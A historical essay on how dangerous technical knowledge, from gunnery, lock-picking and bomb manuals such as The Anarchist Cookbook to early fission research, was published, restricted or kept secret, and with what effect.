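# Dangerous technical information in print: how it was published, how it was controlled, and what that achieved

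## What is dangerous technical information, and why has it been printed?

Dangerous technical information is practical knowledge that is accurate enough to work and that a reader could use to do serious harm. Examples include how a weapon functions, how a poison acts, and where a strong-room door is weak. Most of it was printed for ordinary reasons. Armies needed to train gunners, farmers needed to clear land, inventors wanted patents, and scientists wanted credit for being first to a discovery. Governments, publishers and scientists have tried to keep some of it from readers through court orders, prosecutions, seizures in the post and, quite often, private decisions not to write about it.

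People argued about whether to publish dangerous technical information long before the atomic bomb. In 1537 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia published a book on gunnery and explained in its dedication why he had once burned his notes on the subject. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two of London's most trusted locks, and people argued over whether anyone should discuss lock-picking in public. Tartaglia makes the case for silence before abandoning it, and Hobbs's supporters make the case for openness. The locks also provide harmless examples for explaining the subject's terms.

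### The terms

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He gave the example of a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the family will be back. He left aside harm from false information, such as a manual whose mistakes can injure the person who follows it.

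Bostrom also classified hazards by what gets passed on. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard lies in the bare knowledge that something can be done, which is enough to set a capable person to work. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. The London lock firm Bramah met a comic example of this. After Hobbs beat its lock, the firm put an improved one in its Piccadilly window, and later said it had removed that lock only to stop "the impertinent applications of men and boys". Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms but does not try to measure how common or serious they are.

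Dual-use knowledge serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. For example, Tartaglia's book has a part on measuring distance by sight, which both surveyors and gunners need. No editor could have made it useless to gunners while keeping it useful to surveyors.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and personal contact and that a written text does not convey. A writer in *Fraser's Magazine* complained in November 1852 that Hobbs had taught his method to every lock-picker in England who had "the requisite tools and fingers", where the fingers stand for tacit skill. Bramah's firm reported that Hobbs's own best workman had failed to pick one of its ordinary box locks, and that another man had spent his evenings for a year on a cellar-door lock without success. These reports need some caution because the firm sold locks. The skill a reader needs depends on how much the text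 supplies. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) sets out a scale for software that runs from a mere idea, through detailed papers, to a ready-made product, and it fits books fairly well.

Counterfactual availability means what a reader could have learned anyway if a particular text had never appeared. The *Fraser's* writer also raised this point, and said the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had explained how to pick both London locks nearly twenty years earlier. If so, Hobbs revealed nothing that wasn't already in print. Yet the writer thought very few people had known, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes", which suggests that information can be in a standard reference work for two decades without reaching many of the people who might use it.

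In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term counterfactual possession for the possibility that would-be attackers would get the information even if it were not published. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. They might also read it in someone else's publication, but Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to disregard that possibility, because everyone in a field could use it to excuse their own decision to publish. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They add that a text most helps people of middling ability, who can apply the information but could not have discovered it themselves. This help is called uplift, meaning how much a source raises a person's chance of success above what other available sources would allow.

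Prior restraint is an official order that stops a text before publication, as opposed to punishment afterwards. In the 1980s the British government sought such orders against *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls the book rather dull and cites it as an example of censorship that backfired, because the attempted ban helped make it a bestseller.

### The kinds of print

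Armies publish official manuals because they train thousands of people who will soon leave or be posted elsewhere. Having veterans teach recruits one at a time is too slow, and a soldier who guesses how to handle munitions endangers his own side first.

Trade and farming handbooks served a similar purpose for civilians. The French *Art du Serrurier* of 1767 gave locksmiths 290 folio pages and 42 plates, with the tools drawn in detail. Farming handbooks explained how to blast tree stumps and poison vermin, jobs that farmers would have done anyway and did more safely with instructions.

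Textbooks and encyclopedias serve students and also people who have to judge a technical matter without practising it, such as a householder choosing a lock. *Lock*, an article of almost 17,000 words in the 1860 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, described frankly which designs gave little security, beginning with the Egyptian lock of 4,000 years before.

With a patent, the state grants the inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a description full enough for others to build the invention once the monopoly ends. Because this exchange depends on disclosure, secrecy is awkward to add later.

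Journal papers and the printed proceedings of learned societies let other specialists check a result, repeat it and see who reached it first. Hobbs's collaborators believed that the first public account of his method was a paper the engineer Paul Hodge read to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers on 30 June 1851. A London firm printed it with a plate showing the instruments.

News magazines serve a different reader, the citizen who wants to know whether officials and manufacturers deserve trust. *Fraser's* wrote about locks because the jury of the Great Exhibition had declined to say which were secure. Technical detail can be the evidence for a complaint against officials or manufacturers, and an editor who removes it may leave the reader with an unsupported claim.

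Manuals sold to amateurs are harder to classify. The historian Ann Larabee calls them popular weapons manuals, and *The History of Do-It-Yourself Weapons and Explosives Manuals in America* (Anderson, 2016), a review of her book, names *The Anarchist Cookbook* (1971) as the most famous. The same facts can appear in an army manual and an amateur one, but the sellers expect different buyers with different purposes. In a 1997 report, the US Justice Department took up the separate question of whether buyers then do anything violent.

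### Where control can act

People have tried to stop dangerous texts at every stage between author and reader. According to Anderson, Larabee's history centers on arguments over the publication, distribution or possession of the manuals, and so over the stage at which the law should intervene.

| Point | What someone can do there | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Keep silent, leave out details, ask for a review first | Anyone else who finds the same thing |
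| Funder | Attach secrecy or a right of review to the money | Work that others pay for |
| Printer | Refuse the job; officials can license presses or seize sheets | Presses abroad, private duplicating |
| Publisher or journal | Reject, cut or delay | Rival publishers |
| Post and customs | Refuse to carry copies, or seize them at the border | Copies that travel by hand |
| Bookseller | Decline to stock the title | Copies already sold, sales by mail |
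| Library | Restrict access or withdraw the book | Private copies, notes and photocopies |
| Reader | Police and courts can punish possession or use | What the reader has already learned |

Controls at the top of the table involve few people and few copies, but they come before anyone knows who will read the text or what they will do with it. A court that tries a reader knows a good deal about that reader, but by then hundreds of other households may have the book. Prior restraint usually falls on the publisher or the printer, the last points at which one order can cover the whole edition.

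### Tartaglia burns his papers

Tartaglia acted at the first of these points, on himself. He had reason to dislike war. According to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, he was wounded in the face as a boy when the French sacked Brescia in 1512, and he took his name, which means "stammerer", from the speech defect the wound left.

Tartaglia gave his account in a letter to the Duke of Urbino, dated 20 December 1537, which opens *Nova scientia*. *Metallurgy, Ballistics and Epistemic Instruments* (Valleriani 2013) prints the letter with an English translation. Tartaglia admitted in it that he had never fired a gun. In 1531 a bombardier friend in Verona had asked him how to aim a cannon for the longest shot, and he worked out by geometry that the barrel should point 45 degrees above the horizon. The next year two gunners bet money on the question and tested it in a field outside the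 city. The shot at Tartaglia's angle went 1,972 perches, and the other went 1,872. He thought the difference looked wrong and blamed the measuring, the report or the loading. By then he was absorbed in the subject, and he went on to study incendiary mixtures and the ranges of guns in general.

He then came to think that perfecting such an art was "a reproachful, vituperative and cruel thing". He says that he shredded and burned all his calculations and writings on it. He refused to teach what he still remembered, either for friendship or for money, although many people asked.

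The Ottoman advance changed Tartaglia's mind. With "the wolf" about to enter the Christian flock, he no longer thought it permissible to keep such things hidden, and he regretted the lost years of work. But he printed only the three theoretical books of the five he had planned, on motion, the paths of projectiles and measuring distance. The other two were to contain material a gunner could have used directly, with firing tables in the fourth and incendiaries in the fifth. He told the duke that he would share these only in handwriting or by word of mouth, "because of several reasons" that he did not list. This let him choose who received them.

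Tartaglia is the only source for the burning. He was writing to a general whose favour he wanted, and his letter also advertised two unpublished books. Even if he embellished the story, the letter is a valuable record of how a man might reason about the problem.

Burning the papers makes sense only if the knowledge would otherwise stay unknown. That is plausible for the geometry, and he claimed that one of his results had never occurred to anyone, ancient or modern. It is much less plausible for gunnery as a craft, since bombardiers had been setting their guns with a quadrant for over a century. His later decision to publish depends on a different belief, that a book can help one side without helping the other. He meant to instruct "every Christian", but any buyer who could read Italian could use the printed book, and the motto on his title page is "The way is open to all" (translated by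 Swetz and Katz in *Mathematical Treasures*). He could choose his audience only for the parts he planned to pass on in handwriting or in speech.

Tartaglia hardly considered repair, though towns could rebuild their walls to withstand artillery, and many did, over decades and at ruinous cost. He offered his own side gunners better prepared both to attack and to defend.

### The lock dispute of 1851

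Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and told a party of scientific men in the Crystal Palace that every lock made in the country could easily be picked. On 22 July 1851, in front of eleven witnesses, he opened a Chubb lock on the door of a Westminster vault in 25 minutes, then locked it again in seven. He then took up a challenge that had stood in Bramah's window for many years, which offered two hundred guineas to anyone who could open a certain padlock. This took him 51 hours over sixteen days. Bramah paid under protest, complaining that nobody had watched Hobbs work and that part of his apparatus was screwed to the surrounding wood, which a burglar could not have done to an iron door without someone noticing.

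Two years later the science writer Charles Tomlinson edited a small handbook on the subject, *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). George Dodd wrote it from materials supplied by Hobbs, who also corrected the proofs. In it, Hobbs and Dodd answered the "well-meaning persons" who feared that open discussion would teach dishonesty. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and had known a good deal about picking locks long before locksmiths discussed it. They argued that if a lock is weak, dishonest people will be the first to exploit it, so silence keeps only honest people ignorant. They compared this to the recent scandal over adulterated milk, where the milkmen already knew about the practice and the exposure taught customers to look more closely. They added that discussion would also push inventors to make better locks. A computer-security blog at New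 York University has reprinted the passage.

The handbook itself gives grounds to doubt how much the rogues knew. In a later chapter, Hobbs and Dodd say that probably no one suspected before the trials that English locks could be opened so easily. They also quote a lecture in which Chubb said that first-rate burglars bribe servants, take impressions and have false keys made, and quietly give up if the locks look too strong. Such burglars were capable, but they were not using Hobbs's method of picking locks. The people known to have had the idea were engineers. One of them, a Mr Farey, outlined it at a meeting before the Exhibition but dismissed it because he thought Bramah's workmanship was too accurate for it to succeed.

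Lockmakers also stood to gain from the idea of the expert burglar. Churchill argues in *Security and Visions of the Criminal* that the Victorian security industry helped to change people's idea of a professional criminal. Hobbs was promoting an American lock, and Churchill treats the contests as a form of marketing in *The spectacle of security* (2015). He finds that they did less to improve products or reassure customers than many firms had hoped.

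The case for openness is stronger when it comes to repair. Chubb changed the inside of its locks after the method became public. Bramah took its padlock apart, found that it was forty years old and inferior to its current work, and told Tomlinson's publisher in May 1853 that it had corrected the defects. A locksmith named Garbutt in turn tried to open Hobbs's American lock. He saw it taken to pieces, received a smaller one to practise on, and had thirty days alone with the original, but returned it unopened. Two of the three arbitrators were American exhibitors, but the result at least fits the view that a good lock need not depend on a secret design.

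All this helps people about to buy a lock. It does much less for those who already have one, because they must hear of the weakness, believe it and pay for a replacement, while any thief who reads the same article can start at once. A software company can often send out a correction within weeks, but someone has to go and change each lock. Shevlane and Dafoe treat the effort and expense of a fix as one of the main factors in whether publication helps attackers or defenders. They cite a researcher who in 2003 published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices, hotels and apartment blocks. He said there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys.

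## Who wrote and sold weapons manuals?

Hobbs's supporters could point to honest readers who had locks to choose, but Johann Most, a German anarchist living in New York, wrote for people who wanted to overthrow their rulers by force. In 1885 he published *The Science of Revolutionary Warfare*, a 74-page handbook on explosives and poisons drawn mostly from sources anyone could consult. The better-known weapons manuals since then have mostly been compiled in a similar way, so it is a little odd that officials have worried much more about the manuals than about their sources. In *The Wrong Hands*, the fullest history of these books, Larabee (2015) argues that officials have reacted more to who held a manual than to what it taught.

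### Johann Most and the Haymarket trial

Johann Most edited an anarchist newspaper, *Freiheit*, in which he called for assassinations and printed some of the instructions he later collected in his manual. In 1884 he took a factory job to learn how to make explosives. He took the rest of his information from official reports on explosions and published manufacturing processes, partly to avoid censorship. His own contribution was to rewrite this material for workers with little money. Like other anarchists of the time, he thought that chemistry could make up for the state's advantage in weapons.

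Most's instructions were not very good. He admitted in the book that his method for making dynamite was only approximate and that the factory product was more dependable. The anarchist Emma Goldman said that she and Alexander Berkman had tried to make bombs from the book and failed. Readers probably struggled partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge Most had gained in a factory. About twenty years later the Italian anarchist Luigi Galleani produced an updated manual, *La Salute è in voi* ("Health Is in You"), that was meant to be more effective, which suggests that Most's version had not worked.

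Most's book had more effect in a courtroom. On 4 May 1886 someone threw a bomb at police at a labour rally near Haymarket Square in Chicago, killing an officer, Mathias Degan. Others died of their wounds or in the shooting that followed. The state tried eight anarchists for Degan's murder without identifying the bomber.

On 23 July the prosecutor, Julius Grinnell, offered the jury an English translation of the book. *Illinois vs. August Spies et al. trial transcript no. 1*, in the Haymarket Affair Digital Collection, records the lawyers' argument. One defence lawyer, Foster, said the book had no more to do with anyone in Chicago than with people in Constantinople or London. Another, Salomon, said the state had not shown who threw the bomb or that the defendants had encouraged him. The judge, Joseph Gary, rejected that argument, citing testimony that people had sold the book at gatherings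 and that the *Arbeiter-Zeitung*, the newspaper some of the defendants worked for, had advertised it free of charge. Grinnell added that, according to one witness, the defendant Adolph Fischer had admitted getting some of his ideas about dynamite from it. Gary left the jury to decide whether the defendants were teaching "how to kill people".

The jury convicted all eight. Illinois hanged four of them, and another killed himself in jail. Governor John Peter Altgeld pardoned the three survivors in 1893, "at the cost of his own political career", according to *Chicago Anarchists on Trial*.

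The transcript shows that Gary admitted Most's book because of testimony that people around the defendants had sold and advertised it, not just owned it. This supports a narrower claim than Howard Segal (2015) makes in his review of *The Wrong Hands*, where he writes that the book needed only to have been near the defendants to convict them. But Gary did not require the state to show that the bomber had read Most, and the argument that day did not address the public reports Most had copied.

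### How the army's manuals reached civilians

By the 1960s American authors had a much better source to copy, the manuals of the US Army. The Army wrote about improvised weapons because its Special Forces trained guerrillas behind enemy lines, where a unit could not count on fresh supplies and might have to use what it found. Some of these fighters had little schooling, so short steps and plenty of drawings made sense. Unfortunately, instructions that a new recruit could follow also suited amateurs at home. The best-known result is the *Improvised Munitions Handbook* of 1969, which grew out of work at the Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia. Other manuals dealt with demolition, an ordinary job for army engineers, and with booby traps, which soldiers had to recognise as well as set.

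In the United States, a work that federal employees write as part of their duties has no copyright, so a private firm could photograph an army manual, bind it in a new cover and sell it without permission. The army could classify a manual or limit who received it, but once an unclassified copy had reached a library or a surplus dealer, the government could not use copyright to stop a reprint. Larabee describes small paramilitary publishers of the 1960s that drew largely on military sources and sold to a growing number of do-it-yourself weapons makers.

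A straight reprint was as reliable as the original and kept its cautions. Writers who borrowed from the manuals and reworded them could easily introduce errors and drop the cautions. William Powell did both in *The Anarchist Cookbook*, the most famous popular weapons manual.

### The Anarchist Cookbook

Powell, born in December 1949, was managing a New York bookshop in 1968 when he received his draft card for the Vietnam War. According to the Bangor Daily News' *William Powell, author who later renounced his notorious volume The Anarchist Cookbook* (2017), he started the book that year because he was angry that he might be sent to fight. In a *Harper's* article that Longreads (2015) excerpted, Gabriel Thompson writes that Powell spent months going through the card catalogue of the New York Public Library, and calls most of the book "a cut-and-paste creation".

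Powell said he had drawn mostly on US Special Forces manuals, according to Powerbase's *The Anarchist Cookbook*. In *The legacy of William Powell and The Anarchist Cookbook* (2017), an essay for Oxford University Press, Larabee mentions police books on bomb disposal and reprints of military manuals, and concludes that nothing in the *Cookbook* was new. Parts of it were therefore probably copied from copies. The *Anarchist Cookbook FAQ* compares it with the army's field manual on demolitions. The manual explains at length why one kind of structure is difficult to bring down, but Powell leaves this out. In several other places he simplified the discussion or seems to have made it up.

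About thirty publishers rejected the manuscript of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, according to CBLDF, an American group that defends free speech in comics. Lyle Stuart, who treated hostile attention as free advertising, accepted it. In January 1971 he told a news agency that many of his staff had thought the book too dangerous to publish and that his stockholders were in a state of shock. He had overruled them. He said he hadn't printed the book to make money, but it looked as though it would. A clipping of the news story is in the FBI's file on the book, released in 2011. The thirty refusals were a fairly strong private control, but they failed to stop publication because one more publisher was willing.

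Readers of such clippings wrote to J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, to ask why he allowed the book. He answered that the FBI "has no control over material published through the mass media". The White House also asked for information, and George Mahon, a Texas congressman, asked what authority the federal government had in the matter.

The FBI Laboratory reviewed the text in early 1971. Its examiners found that it was compiled from other publications and was mostly accurate but often oversimplified. They judged the drugs chapter a mixture of fact and fancy, and the section on eavesdropping a rehash of old techniques. The explosives chapter worried them more. They could not call its procedures incorrect, but some were incomplete and therefore dangerous to anyone who followed them. They also thought a novice with a very basic background in explosives could use some of the material.

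Powell found the manuals he used in a public library, but accounts of their classification differ. The examiners seem to have believed that the army had only recently begun to classify them, while the Los Angeles Times' *William Powell, author of counterculture manifesto ‘The Anarchist Cookbook’, dies at 66* (2017) describes some of his sources as declassified.

The FBI then asked the Justice Department whether publishing the book broke federal law. Officials concluded that the book did not incite forcible resistance to the law, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and a free press therefore protected it. According to the Los Angeles Times, the FBI also decided that intervening would only increase interest in the book. One FBI memorandum proposed reviewing the *Cookbook* in the Bureau's bulletin for police officers, because the book might prompt attacks on them.

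Much of the file is about the people behind the book. Agents traced the career of Peter Bergman, who wrote the preface, through left-wing groups in 1930s Germany, his arrest by the Gestapo and his journey across Russia and Japan to California. They noted Stuart's sympathy for Fidel Castro and checked whether Powell had a criminal record. Larabee's thesis predicts this sort of curiosity. But the government did not suppress Stuart's book, even though he was already on the FBI's Security Index, a list of people it might detain in a national emergency.

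The number of copies Stuart and his successors sold is hard to establish. In January 1971 he said that a first edition of 6,500 was almost sold out, and by the end of the month the FBI had heard reports of 50,000 copies. The obituaries of 2017 put the figure at two million. The Bangor Daily News qualified it with "reportedly". The Los Angeles Times counted printed and downloaded copies together, while The Week's *Anarchist Cookbook author William Powell is dead at 66* gives the same figure without downloads. None of them named a source.

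Powell's earnings allow a rough check on the figure of two million copies. He said he had made $50,000 at best, which would mean about 84,000 to 168,000 copies at a royalty of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5.95 paperback. His terms may have been worse, and he stopped receiving royalties at some point, so this estimate is little guide to later decades. But if two million is right, most of those copies must have come after his royalties ended, or from downloads.

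By the late 1970s Powell had become a Christian and a teacher, and he wanted the book out of print. He could not withdraw it, because Stuart, the publisher, had held the copyright from the start. In a statement reprinted in the *Anarchist Cookbook FAQ*, Powell recalled Stuart telling him that the decision belonged to Stuart as the copyright holder. The army had likewise held no copyright that it could use to stop Powell from publishing the same material.

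Steven Schragis bought Stuart's company in 1991. The *Cookbook* was the only one of some 2,000 titles that he stopped publishing, because he thought it had no positive social purpose. Stuart's next firm, Barricade Books, kept it in print, and Delta Press of Arkansas bought the rights in 2002. Powell disowned the book in a note on Amazon in 2000, and in 2013 he asked again in the *Guardian* for it to go out of print. It was still on sale when he died in 2016.

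### The mail-order trade

Delta Press was one of several firms that sold such books mainly by post. Two army veterans, Peder Lund and Robert K. Brown, founded Paladin Press in Colorado in 1970 and built a list of military-style manuals. Michael Hoy started Loompanics Unlimited in East Lansing, Michigan, in 1975. Lansing City Pulse's *Explosive contents*, an article based on an interview with Larabee, describes it as an anarchist press that promoted life off the grid and out of the government's reach. Many manuals in this market derived from military or corporate ones, which kept the publishers' expenses low, especially when they reprinted a government text and had no author to pay.

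Firms sold the manuals through catalogues, which reached people who lived far from any shop willing to stock such titles. A good catalogue was entertaining enough to read for its own sake. Firms also advertised in magazines for gun owners and would-be mercenaries. Dealers took tables at gun shows, where customers could pay cash without leaving their names on a mailing list. Sellers could not know which buyers were collectors, which were novelists looking for detail, and which intended harm, and they had little reason to ask.

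Instead, he printed a disclaimer. Publishers commonly said they offered a book for information or academic study only and took no responsibility for what readers did with it. The cover of the *Cookbook* warned that its topics were illegal and constituted "a threat", and Powell added that it was not for "children or morons". These disclaimers were meant to protect the publisher, but they also assured customers that the contents were real. One Californian who had watched a salesman offering the *Cookbook* told Hoover to look at the warning on the back cover, which he plainly saw as evidence against the book.

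Larabee, in an essay for Oxford University Press, says she thinks most people who wrote these manuals wanted to show that, in a country with free speech, they could defy the government by explaining how to build a bomb. This fits Powell fairly well but the mail-order firms less well, since they had printers to pay and kept the manuals on sale for decades after such defiance had lost its novelty.

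The trade faded without any general ban. Paladin stopped selling one title, *Hit Man*, in 1999 as part of a lawsuit settlement, but stayed in business until 2017, when it closed after Lund's death. Loompanics had already closed in 2006. By then much of the same material was free online, which probably hurt the catalogues more than prosecution did.

### Text files and Inspire

By the early 1990s, people were typing or scanning parts of the *Cookbook* into plain text files and sharing them on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and on university file servers. Others added their own sections. Many of the files carried the pseudonym "The Jolly Roger" and included subjects Powell hadn't covered.

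Powell had at least used real reference works. According to the *Anarchist Cookbook FAQ*, many of the online files took much of their content "from pure imagination". Readers could not easily tell which passages came from the army and which a teenager had invented. Lansing City Pulse notes that the title became a general name for bomb-making manuals. This made Powell's campaign even more hopeless, because persuading the copyright owner would no longer have removed the files.

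*Inspire*, an English-language online magazine launched by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen in 2010, looked more professional, with designed pages, interviews and articles. Its editor, Samir Khan, was an American citizen who had run a jihadist website from North Carolina before he moved to Yemen. His colleague Anwar al-Awlaki, also an American, was a fluent preacher with a following on YouTube. Both men could address British and American readers in familiar language. The first issue included an article on making a bomb at home, with a jokey title about the reader's mother's kitchen. A CIA drone strike killed both men in September 2011.

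A magazine of this kind offered instruction to sympathisers who would never reach a training camp. Most's book had a similar purpose, though he had no organisation like al-Qaeda behind him. Larabee's essay groups the *Inspire* article with manuals that have a mocking, adolescent tone and whose writers do not chiefly care whether anyone builds the bomb. That seems wrong for Khan, who worked for a group that openly wanted attacks. Larabee herself calls the article very dangerous and says that the Boston Marathon bombers used it.

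### How far Larabee's thesis holds

The best evidence for the thesis comes from comparing the manuals with their sources. Pacific Standard's *Shelf Help* summarises Larabee's finding that newspapers, textbooks and government guides almost always contained the same information, usually in a more accurate form. Yet hearings and trials mostly singled out the amateur guides, which Larabee attributes to their "aura of deviance". In one of her examples, Joe Biden co-sponsored a bill against bomb-making instructions on the internet. He read a recipe into the *Congressional Record*, which put it online as well.

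Anderson credits the *Cookbook* with "an important instructional role" in the domestic terrorism of the 1960s and 1970s, and names among its users the Weather Underground, a left-wing group that carried out bombings in the 1970s. The book can't have played that role in the 1960s, because it appeared in January 1971, ten months after three members of the group blew themselves up while making bombs in a Greenwich Village house. Stuart promoted the book by claiming that the three would have survived if they had known what was in it. According to Lansing City Pulse, the Weather Underground drew extensively on the *Blasters' Handbook*, a less notorious manual that the chemical company DuPont issued for construction and other commercial work.

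But a deviant book may also be more convenient. A reader named Ray commented under Larabee's essay that libraries do hold the material, but that putting it in one volume saves trouble for someone who means harm. He has a point, because a compilation is most useful to the people of middling ability whom Shevlane and Dafoe worry about. Powell's shortcuts, however, made his book less useful by leaving out details that a careful user would need. To show that officials were reacting only to the book's reputation, Larabee would have to show that its convenience did little to help people cause harm, and a comparison of accuracy cannot show that.

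Courts also have a fair reason to ask who held a manual, because prosecutors often have to prove what a defendant intended. A manual found beside a list of targets suggests a different intent from the same manual on a historian's shelf. Larabee objects that prosecutors have used the book itself as the proof. She writes that courts have let reading matter supply "a damning psychological portrait" of defendants, some of them innocent, although nobody understands well enough how reading inspires people to act. Segal adds that prosecutors have hardly cared when a defendant was too inept to build anything from the instructions. The objection is strong when a manual is the main evidence and much weaker when it is one item among many.

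In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of Audrey Kurth Cronin's book on terrorism and technology, the historian Randall Law calls *The Wrong Hands* in many ways the most important predecessor of Cronin's work. He notes that the earlier book largely concentrates on what the manuals mean for free speech and democracy. Cronin is more interested in why terrorists adopt some inventions and not others, and she looks at the social changes that follow when a technology is open to everyone. From that angle, Most's pamphlet is a small part of the history of dynamite, which mines and building firms were already using in large quantities.

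Larabee's choice of evidence also favours her conclusion. She relies heavily on trials and hearings, where someone has usually identified a suspect or a threat before the book is mentioned. Manuals that sat in garages for thirty years without causing trouble left few records. The FBI's 1971 correspondence is valuable partly because it shows that officials read a manual, disliked it and its publisher, and decided to do nothing.

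## How was nuclear physics kept out of print between 1939 and 1950?

In 1939 physicists were still discovering the facts that mattered in nuclear physics, and they sent them to a handful of journals. Withholding their papers could therefore hide much more than withholding a weapons manual, since such manuals mostly repeated what libraries already held. In January of that year physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron, one of the particles inside atoms, strikes it. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If it also releases neutrons, these can split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

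Over the next eleven years, physicists and the US government tried to keep this knowledge from enemies, first by voluntary silence, then by publishing a strictly limited official account, then by law, and in 1950 by destroying copies of a magazine.

### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He took out a patent on the idea and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, writes that a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict the use of his work. The patent made Szilard's British colleagues suspect that he was after money.

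By 1939 Szilard was in New York and wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris and at the time signed himself Joliot. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot that nobody should publish if fission did release neutrons. According to Weart's summary, the letter said only that physicists might need to hold back results, and that Szilard would cable if they agreed. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without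 mentioning secrecy. The Paris group supposed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March it reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing at Columbia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing.

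Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but hold the papers until printing them seemed safe. Meanwhile, the physicists would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. This addressed one of the main objections to withholding results, that someone else would publish first and take the credit. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

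Joliot refused the proposal. Around 5 April his team replied that it was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect of fission. Joliot cabled back that he thought they should publish.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official 1945 account, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart, who had the cables and the recollections of Joliot's colleagues, gives a longer list of reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he could tell, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. He needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear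 power, which he expected long before any bomb. He also did not believe that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany.

These were sensible reasons, but the refusal had consequences within weeks. On 22 April *Nature* printed the Paris group's estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to theirs. Weart thinks Szilard's effort had come "within an inch of success". That seems generous, since any competent reader could already have learned from the March paper that fission releases neutrons.

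### The committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish on it much as before. Szilard asked a US government committee on uranium to do something about secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who had not yet made a name and would be giving up publications. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

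Szilard had already begun trying to keep research out of print. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and asked the journal not to print it. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that a common material would suit a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist in the Columbia group, eventually asked him to keep the measurement secret, and he did.

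That measurement is the best evidence that the silence achieved anything. Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on the material. They turned to a rare substitute and never obtained enough of it. Shevlane and Dafoe's counterfactual possession, in which an opponent gets the information anyway, did not happen here because the German result was wrong. A paper by Fermi might have corrected it. Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The evidence doesn't support much more than that, since a working reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb.

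In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner described and had not seen its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

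Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, whom Szilard had won over in long conversations, set up a more dependable arrangement. Breit had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and at a meeting of its research council he proposed a committee to control publication. He became chairman of the committee's uranium subcommittee and began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. An editor who had doubts about a paper sent it to Breit, who mailed it to the other members and then told the editor whether to print it. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

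This prepublication review had no legal force, but editors complied. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier, but German troops were now overrunning France. According to Weart, the subcommittee controlled all American publication on fission within a few weeks. Smyth called the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication", but noted that war work soon occupied most physicists, so hardly any papers reached the committee. It is therefore hard to say how much of the lack of publications in the later war years was due to Breit's plan.

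The *Physical Review* held two letters from the discoverers of plutonium until after the war, according to *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein's review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. One appeared in 1946 with omissions to satisfy the new declassification rules and a note that the discoverers had withheld it voluntarily. APS News (2024) describes a folder of letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish such work.

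### Flerov notices the gap

Readers can also learn from the absence of papers. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. During the war, Flerov found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. This account appears in a 1995 New York Review of Books article on David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

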